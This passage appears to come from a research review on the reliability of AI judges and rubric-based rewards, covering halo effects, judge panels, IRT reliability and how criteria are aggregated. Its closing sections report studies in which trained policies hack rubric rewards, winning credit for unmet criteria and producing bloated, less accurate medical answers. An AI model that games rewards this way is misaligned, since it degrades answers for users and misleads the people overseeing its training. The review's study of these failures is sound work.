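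Another possible explanation is a halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike documented in human ratings in 1920. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* has judges mark one criterion at a time to avoid this effect. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem, where a judge's mark on one criterion changes with the other criteria it is marking, even though the response stays the same.

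Feuer and colleagues also had judges rate correctness, conciseness and style in isolation. The scores changed greatly but the ranking of models stayed largely the same, so they conclude that scoring the criteria together did not cause the problems. A stable ranking doesn't rule out a halo effect, though, because a judge could score every criterion from its first impression of a response and still rank the models correctly.

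An intervention, such as adding a factual error and checking whether the style rating falls, would be more informative. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges with small edits that changed either a text's substance or only its register. The judges scored 0.945 for ignoring changes of register but only 0.319 for responding to changes of substance. Judges that miss changes of substance can be poor instruments even if they agree with one another and with themselves.

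### Halo in essay marks

The most careful measurement of halo in AI judges is *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026). Sunkavalli registered the main hypotheses and analyses in advance and had 12 judges mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam. Each judge marked every essay three times on five competencies, worth 200 points each.

Good writers tend to do well on all the competencies, so raw correlations between competencies were no use as evidence of halo. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a many-facet Rasch model, which predicts each mark from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. The residual is the actual mark minus the predicted mark. If a judge's residuals on different competencies tend to be high for the same essays, that judge has an overall impression of those essays that the model doesn't account for.

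The average correlation between residuals was 0.26. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had the lowest value, 0.15, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest, 0.49. The raw correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, so halo by this measure is real but much smaller than it would appear from the raw correlations.

Whether people show less halo depends on the method. The planned comparison used trained raters of two sets of English essays. Their residual correlations were between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, which made the judges look slightly worse than people overall. Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges mark the same English essays and fitted one model to judges and people together:

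| | Judges, median (range) | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.19 (0.07–0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set | 0.37 (0.27–0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

People now seem to show more halo, although their marks haven't changed. This may be because of how the model estimates an essay's quality. With only two human raters, each one's overall impression makes up half of the estimate, so much of it is left out of the residuals. Once 11 AI judges are added, the estimate is mostly their consensus, so a person who likes an essay more than they do has high residuals on every trait, which counts as halo. If this explanation is right, the joint model is biased in the judges' favour. Sunkavalli regards the comparison as unresolved and notes that the second analysis came after the first result was known.

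There is clearer evidence that marking each competency in a separate call reduces halo. When six cheaper judges did this, the median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges. The essays were the same, so about half of the residual correlation came from marking all the competencies in one reply.

### What a judge's internal features contain

An AI judge that gives similar scores on different criteria may still distinguish those criteria internally. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examines this in two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. The models rated 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, with a separate prompt for each criterion.

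Haldar and colleagues recorded the judge's internal state just before it gave its rating and used a sparse autoencoder to break that state down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each criterion, they selected the features that were active more often on either the summaries experts had rated highly or those they had rated poorly. This left 42 to 87 features per criterion.

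They split the summaries in half and repeated the selection on each half to find out whether the criteria had different features. The two selections overlapped by 86 percent in Gemma and 83 percent in Qwen for the same criterion, but by 62 and 40 percent for different criteria. A judge whose internal state contained only a general impression of quality would not show this gap.

The gap doesn't prove that the judge applies the criteria separately, because the selection also used different expert ratings for each criterion. Even if the judge's internal state were the same under all four prompts, some of its features could match the experts' coherence ratings and others their fluency ratings.

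Haldar and colleagues then trained probes to predict the expert ratings from the selected features. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and criterion, the probe agreed with the experts better than the judge's own rating did. The difference was largest for fluency, where the judges' ratings agreed with the experts less than chance would predict:

| Fluency, agreement with experts (1 = perfect, 0 = chance) | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
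|---|---|---|
| Judge's rating | −0.42 | −0.11 |
| Judge's rating probabilities, refitted to expert ratings | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Probe on selected features | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Most of the improvement comes from learning the experts' scale. The summaries were all in lower case and the fluency criterion mentions capitalisation errors, so the judges may have marked everything down for a fault that the experts ignored. The remaining gain of about 0.2 suggests that some information about fluency is missing from the rating. The evidence is correlational, as Haldar and colleagues point out, so it doesn't show that the judges use these features when they rate.

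The ratings themselves differed from one criterion to another. Agreement between the ratings on two criteria, averaged over all pairs, was 0.10 for Gemma and 0.06 for Qwen, close to the experts' 0.05 and far below the 0.45 of crowdworkers who rated the same summaries. Using a separate prompt for each criterion may have helped keep the ratings distinct. But this statistic also falls when a judge is stricter on one criterion than on another, even if both sets of ratings put the summaries in the same order, so the figures aren't comparable with Feuer and colleagues' rank correlations.

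### Several judges of one quality

A developer can ask several judges for one overall score each and average the scores, instead of asking one judge about five criteria. This treats the judges as reflective indicators, like thermometers in one room, and averaging works well if their errors are independent. Human annotators' errors are not fully independent, and AI judges' errors may be even less so, because the judges often learn from similar data.

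Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, add shared influences to the model. With one such influence, or confounder, it becomes

y_i = λ_i q + κ_i c + ε_i

where y_i is judge i's score, q is true quality, c is something like verbosity, and κ_i is how strongly the judge responds to it. Suppose q and c are independent, every judge has λ = 0.6 and κ = 0.5, and each score has a variance of 1. Compare this with judges who have the same λ but entirely independent errors. The average score correlates with true quality as follows:

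| Number of judges | Independent errors | Shared confounder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.77 |

With the confounder, the correlation between judges is also higher (0.61 instead of 0.36), so someone who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would prefer the worse panel.

CARE tries to separate q from c without knowing the right answers. It starts from the inverse of the judges' covariance matrix, which shows which pairs of judges remain related once all the others are taken into account. Zhao and colleagues split this inverse into a sparse part, for direct links between a few pairs of judges, and a low-rank part, for hidden factors that affect many judges at once. One version, CARE-SVD, estimates the factors from the low-rank part. The other, CARE-Tensor, finds three groups of judges that are independent of one another once the hidden factors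 are fixed. It then multiplies three scores, one from each group, and averages the products, which gives information that pairwise correlations lack.

Neither version can identify the quality factor from the scores alone. By default, Zhao and colleagues choose the factor that accounts for the most shared variation, assuming that quality affects the judges' scores more than any other shared influence does. When that assumption is doubtful, they suggest checking against a small set of human ratings or choosing the factor that affects the judges most evenly.

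The identification proof for CARE-SVD also requires the factors' patterns of influence on the judges to be orthogonal, which here means that

Σ λ_i κ_i = 0

if the judges are equally noisy. When every judge responds positively to quality, this can hold only if some judges like long answers and others dislike them. A bias that all judges share in the same direction violates the condition. In the example above, every judge measures the same mixture, 0.6q + 0.5c, and no analysis of their scores could take it apart. Zhao and colleagues prove that small violations cause only small errors, but a liking for length that runs through the whole panel wouldn't be a small violation.

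They tested CARE on 12 datasets with panels of 11 to 20 small open models, using human labels as the standard. On the six datasets with numerical scores, CARE-SVD's error was between 5 and 33 percent lower than that of simple averaging. (The paper's headline figure of 26.8 percent compares CARE with majority voting.) Results were more mixed on the six datasets that called for a classification or a preference:

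| Accuracy (%) | Averaging | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55.1 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| CivilComments | 69.0 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU-Better | 72.6 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU-Safer | 71.7 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP | 63.4 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summarize | 68.3 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

CARE-Tensor beat averaging every time, while CARE-SVD lost to it on three datasets and came close to chance on SHP. The strongest shared factor there may have been something other than quality, and a developer without human labels would have no sure way to tell.

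Zhao and colleagues also tested CARE on answers that Chen and colleagues (2024) had altered without changing the meaning. Adding emojis and formatting moved the combined score by 0.38 points under CARE-SVD, compared with 0.51 under averaging. Adding a fake citation moved it by 0.23 points, compared with 0.33. This is the same kind of test as padding an answer, and it is better evidence that CARE reduces a bias than the correlations between its confounders and response length.

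Some judges also mark higher than others by a constant amount. In Sunkavalli's audit, average marks differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 among judges whose correlations with human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56. These differences don't matter if the same panel marks every essay. But replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the marks by 133 points, which a developer could mistake for a decline in the quality of the essays.

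### One judge under several wordings

Item response theory, which test designers use to estimate ability from exam answers, offers another way to examine a judge. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave seven judges each prompt in four versions: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. Their model is

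P(rating ≥ k) = σ(α_p (θ_j − β_pk))

Here θ_j is the latent quality of response j, α_p is how sharply the judge distinguishes quality under wording p, and β_pk is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a rating of k or more under that wording. All four wordings share θ_j, so the model is reflective, with the wordings as indicators.

Choi and colleagues measure reliability as the share of variance in the estimates of θ that isn't estimation error, and accept 0.7 or higher. They also measure how much the spread of θ within each rating level varies between wordings, and accept variation of up to 10 percent. No judge met both standards on every criterion. More detailed instructions generally made the judges less sensitive to wording, and a five-point scale gave more reliable ratings than a three-point one.

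On HelpSteer2's responses, reliability was between 0.64 and 0.86 for helpfulness but only 0.40 to 0.68 for coherence. The low coherence figures may be due to the responses rather than the judges, since nearly all of the responses are coherent.

The judges were nevertheless closest to people on coherence. Choi and colleagues measured closeness as the distance between the distribution of θ estimated from a judge's ratings and the distribution estimated from human ratings. This distance ignores which response has which value, so a judge that ranked every response in the opposite order to people could still match them perfectly if the distribution were symmetric. When ratings contain little information, the estimates also shrink towards the same average, which makes the two distributions look alike. Choi and colleagues checked the order separately. All seven judges' estimates rose with the human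 scores on the coherence of news summaries, but some fell or levelled off on the perceptual quality of edited images.

High reliability also doesn't make θ the quality of the response, because θ is whatever one judge's ratings have in common under four nearly identical prompts, including any bias that typos and synonyms don't change. For example, a judge that always rewarded length would be very reliable. Sunkavalli found the same limit with repeated marking. Averaging one or two marks per essay was enough for a stable score from every judge, but averaging more didn't make the scores more accurate.

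## Rubric rewards: a composite by design

When an AI judge rates several criteria and also gives an overall verdict, the verdict may not follow from the ratings. A developer can avoid this problem by having the judge rate only the criteria and using a formula to combine the ratings into a reward. Developers use such rewards to train models on tasks where no program can check the answer, such as giving medical advice.

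### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the usual formula. Each prompt has its own rubric, a list of criteria with weights. The judge marks criterion i as met (c_i = 1) or unmet (c_i = 0), and the reward is

r = Σ w_i c_i / Σ w_i

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is.

One of their medical examples is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis. An essential criterion is that the answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents. An important one is that it explains why doctors correct the acidosis only partly at first, and an optional one is that it covers what the patient's base deficit means. In training, these labels became weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. A fourth label, for common mistakes, had a weight between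 0.7 and 1.0.

Here is a shorter, invented rubric for the message "My baby has a fever", with the marks for two answers:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a feverish baby under three months needs urgent care | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains how to take the temperature | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends regular feeds | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains that infections cause most fevers | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
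| Reward with all four criteria | | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Reward without the first criterion | | 0.54 | 1.00 |

With all four criteria, A wins. If the rubric's writer had forgotten the first criterion, B would win with a perfect score, even though it leaves out what the parents most need to know.

### Coverage matters, agreement doesn't

Rubric rewards are the clearest formative case of the seven cases. Someone chooses the components and their weights before any response exists, and the formula has no disturbance term ζ.

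Omitting a criterion therefore changes what the reward measures, just as removing income changes what an index of socioeconomic status measures. Agreement among the three remaining marks wouldn't reveal the omission, because they could match perfectly across a thousand answers even though the reward didn't measure urgent care.

Some rubric designers go further and treat agreement between criteria as a fault. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates rubrics by testing candidate criteria on six sample responses and penalising any set in which two criteria rank the responses alike. But the method rewards agreement between two judges on the same criterion, which makes sense on either reading because both judges are meant to measure the same thing.

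Coverage is harder to achieve. Qian and colleagues had a language model write rubrics for 1,500 prompts that already had experts' criteria. The generated rubrics covered 52 to 57 percent of the experts' criteria according to one AI judge, and 41 to 44 percent according to another. The experts' rubrics were also incomplete, as the judges found that 9 to 27 percent of the generated criteria were valid and relevant but missing from the experts' lists.

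When people score by adding up marks, the composite is easy to recognise in the data. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used regression to recover the missing weights for 1,240 chemistry exam answers, which had yes-or-no marks on each criterion and a total score from teaching assistants. On three of the four questions, the criteria explained at least 98.5 percent of the variance in the scores, and the weights were close to whole numbers. In contrast, the AI judges' verdicts on Arena-Hard Auto left at least 26 percent of the variance unexplained.

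### The weights on paper and the weights in effect

Each mark is still a measurement and can be wrong, so every component of the composite has a reflective equation of its own. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, write the mark on criterion k as

D_k = a_k + Δ_k Y_k + ε_k

Y_k is 1 if the response really meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The average mark is a_k for responses that fail the criterion and a_k + Δ_k for those that meet it, so Δ_k works like a loading. Fan and colleagues use graded marks, which compare the probabilities the judge gives to "yes" and "no".

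Putting this equation into the weighted sum gives criterion k an effective weight of w_k Δ_k. Criteria with equal assigned weights therefore have unequal influence if the judge detects some more clearly than others. With the small language model Mistral-7B as the judge, Δ averaged 22.0 with a standard deviation of 9.3. A criterion one standard deviation above the average had about 2.5 times the influence of one a standard deviation below it.

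Dividing each mark by its Δ, an obvious remedy, made the rankings worse. Fan and colleagues could calculate Δ because they had the true labels. The share of response groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent on one dataset and from 14.9 to 12.4 percent on another.

Part of the reason is that dividing by a small Δ magnifies the error. If the average marks for met and unmet are 0.9 and 0.1 on one criterion but 0.6 and 0.4 on another, dividing by Δ multiplies the errors by 1.25 on the first and by 5 on the second. The weights that define an index are therefore not always the best weights for estimating it from noisy marks.

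### Adding up marks or asking for one score

Gunjal and colleagues call the formula explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the response and the whole rubric, then gives a single rating from 1 to 10. The criteria are the same, but the judge decides how to combine them.

There are good arguments for marking criteria separately. Rao and Callison-Burch's software sends the judge one criterion at a time to limit halo effects. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that when K criteria count equally, a judge's overall comparison of two responses carries roughly 1/K² as much information about the difference on one criterion as a direct comparison on that criterion would. With ten criteria, that is about a hundredth.

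Gunjal and colleagues nevertheless got better results from the overall rating. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and separately on about 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt the policy wrote 16 responses, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. They tested the medical policies on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, which scores answers against physicians' criteria, and the science policies on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. These are the July 2025 results:

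| Reward | HealthBench (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 8.2 | 30.3 |
| Overall rating, no rubric | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Overall rating, judge sees a reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| Weighted sum, same generic criteria for every prompt | 24.7 | 34.9 |
| Weighted sum, rubrics by o3-mini | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Weighted sum, rubrics by GPT-4o | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Overall rating with rubrics by o3-mini | 31.1 | 38.6 |
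| Overall rating with rubrics by GPT-4o | 31.9 | 36.6 |

The overall rating beat the weighted sum in all four comparisons, by 2 to 6 points. The science results are noisy, with standard deviations of up to 5 points over four runs, and the medical results have no error bars. Rubrics also gave little or no advantage over showing the judge a reference answer. The two models wrote the rubrics from the same reference answers, so much of the rubrics' benefit may come from those answers.

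### Why the overall rating might do better

Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a judge weights criteria better than fixed, hand-set weights do, because it can adapt their balance to each prompt. Their other results give this only weak support. In another medical experiment with overall ratings, the full rubrics led to a score of 37.2 percent. Removing the weights changed little (37.6), but keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 35.6, and using generic criteria lowered it to 29.0. The choice of criteria mattered more than the weights assigned to them, though the judge may have applied its own weights.

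A judge who gives an overall rating can also penalize a fault that no criterion mentions. This could be a large advantage, since generated rubrics miss around half of what experts list.

On the reflective reading, the overall rating may instead capture a quality that no list of criteria could fully describe. The HealthBench results can't support this, because HealthBench is itself a weighted sum of criteria. They show only that the overall rating was a better reward for raising another composite score.

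The way the formula combines criteria is another candidate. Under a weighted sum, meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a hard one, and training will push the policy toward the easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this by training Qwen3-4B, another small model, on medical prompts, using the same criteria but different rules for combining them. It measured coverage with HealthBench's criteria for each question. It measured appropriateness with a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were never used in training, such as stating an emergency referral clearly.

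| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with other weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. The policy answered the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message. Changing the weights didn't help, nor did shortening the answers by 42 percent. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 10.7 points that separated the weighted sum from the overall score.

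The paper also looked for the incentive before training, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it.

Most of the overall score's advantage in medicine therefore seems to come from limiting compensation, and a rule that does this can still be a function of the listed criteria. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the judge gave one verdict per group of criteria, and a general impression of the answer could have affected it. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a cleaner design that applies every aggregation rule to the same marks on individual criteria. The medical result doesn't fully hold in science, where grouping the criteria and asking for an overall score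 each recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness. Rewriting the groups as new descriptions recovered 7.5, so the wording of the criteria mattered there too.

A developer could look for a quality the rubric doesn't list by asking two unrelated judges for overall ratings and subtracting what the marks on the criteria predict. Uncorrelated remainders would be mostly noise, but a correlation would mean that both judges were responding to something unlisted. The developer could then try to write it down as a criterion and see whether the correlation disappeared. A correlation that remained after every attempt would be the best evidence for a further quality, unless the judges shared a bias.

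### Same marks, different formulas

In October 2026, Qian and colleagues held the criteria and the judge's marks fixed and changed only how they combined them. The basic rule was a flat weighted sum, with importance ratings from 1 to 5 as weights. The alternatives arranged the criteria in a hierarchy, used a weighting scheme called WU from earlier work, or did both. This is how often each rule picked the better of two responses:

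| Rule | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge (%) | Llama 3.1 405B as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | 73.2 | 73.0 |
| Hierarchy | 72.6 | 71.3 |
| Flat sum, WU weights | 72.2 | 73.3 |
| Hierarchy, WU weights | 72.5 | 71.3 |

Neither the hierarchy nor the new weights gave a consistent gain. If the test covered all 1,500 prompts, chance alone could move each figure by about a point. Qian and colleagues conclude that a rubric's effectiveness depends more on how its criteria are designed than on how their scores are combined.

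That finding doesn't necessarily contradict the collapse in medical appropriateness, because the two experiments tested different things. Qian and colleagues compared ways of distributing weight, which matter little unless criteria conflict, and they didn't test a rule under which failing one criterion cancels credit for others. They also ranked existing responses. Two rules can rank nearly all of those the same way but differ on the unusual responses that a policy learns to write when training rewards them.

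Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, use a rule that does cancel credit. They train models on problems that combine text and images, and compare each step of a solution with a reference solution. The reward is

R = 0.10 F + 0.25 A + 0.75 A S (1 + 0.15 C)

F is 1 if the format is valid, A is 1 if the final answer is correct, S is the share of steps whose results match the reference, and C is 1 if the last step agrees with the reported answer. Because A multiplies S, a response with a wrong final answer gets no credit for its steps.

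Suppose one solution matches the reference on four of five steps but ends with a wrong answer, while another matches on only one step but reaches the right answer by a different route. If both have valid formats and consistent last steps, the first gets a reward of 0.10 and the second gets 0.52. Without A in the last term, the first would get 0.79 and the second would still get 0.52, so the wrong solution would get the higher reward.

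Like the weighted sum, this reward is a composite, but the weight of the steps depends on the answer. They count for a great deal when the answer is right and for nothing when it is wrong. Models trained with the whole method gained 4.0 percentage points on average over their starting versions. The method has several other parts, and Li and colleagues never tested it without the cancelling rule, so the gain isn't evidence for that rule in particular. The reference covers only one route to the answer, so a correct solution that takes another loses credit for its steps.

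A similar rule would suit the essential criteria in a medical rubric. Gunjal and colleagues told their rubric-writing models that a response missing an essential element is invalid. But under their weighted sum, answer B in the fever example still gets a reward of 0.57 despite missing the essential criterion.

### Who chooses the criteria

With a rubric, we can ask who decided that urgent care counts for 1.0 and feeding for 0.3. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, language models chose the criteria and labelled their importance, and the researchers turned the labels into numbers. Anyone who thinks feeding deserves more can argue for a weight higher than 0.3.

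A reward model trained on choices contains the same kind of decisions, but nobody writes them down. A developer would have to run experiments on the model to find out how much feeding advice counts toward its score.

Even in a rubric, some of the weighting is easy to overlook. If the writer splits the advice on feeding into three optional criteria, feeding gets a total weight of 0.9, almost as much as urgent care. The judge also changes the effective weights by recognising some criteria better than others. Implicit aggregation is even less transparent, because the reader can see the criteria but not how the judge balances them.

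### Written criteria can fail too

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate two ways a policy can exploit a rubric. One is to get credit from the judge for criteria that the response doesn't meet. They trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked its marks against those of three stronger models. For a medical policy, they measured the share of newly credited criteria, weighted by importance, that all three models rejected. This share rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. Typically, the response met only half of a two-part criterion, or the judge credited it with a claim it never made. When a stronger judge was used in training, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

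On either reading of the score, these are measurement errors, because the reward is supposed to count only the criteria a response meets and it counts others too.

The second kind of exploitation remains even if the judge applies the rubric correctly, because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the stronger judge to the model it started from. The three reference models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers were more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

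If the rubric defines a good answer, the trained policy did improve, and a critic has to object to the definition. Because the criteria are in writing, Mahmoud and colleagues could sort 12,956 of them by what each one checks and show what was wrong with the definition. Criteria that reward a response for containing something had 90.2 percent of the weight, while those that require the response to be true or to avoid something had 8.6 percent. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent for the first kind and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent for the second.

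A developer can add criteria for accuracy and brevity, but Mahmoud and colleagues doubt that a list of such criteria can ever be complete. Listing the ways an answer could be misleading, bloated or subtly false is harder than listing the facts it should contain.

Judging without a rubric isn't a safe standard either. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gave two AI judges no criteria and had them compare the untrained model with policies trained on weighted sums. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, one in 66 percent of pairs and the other in 94 percent. In science, one preferred it in 90 percent of pairs and the other in 1 percent.
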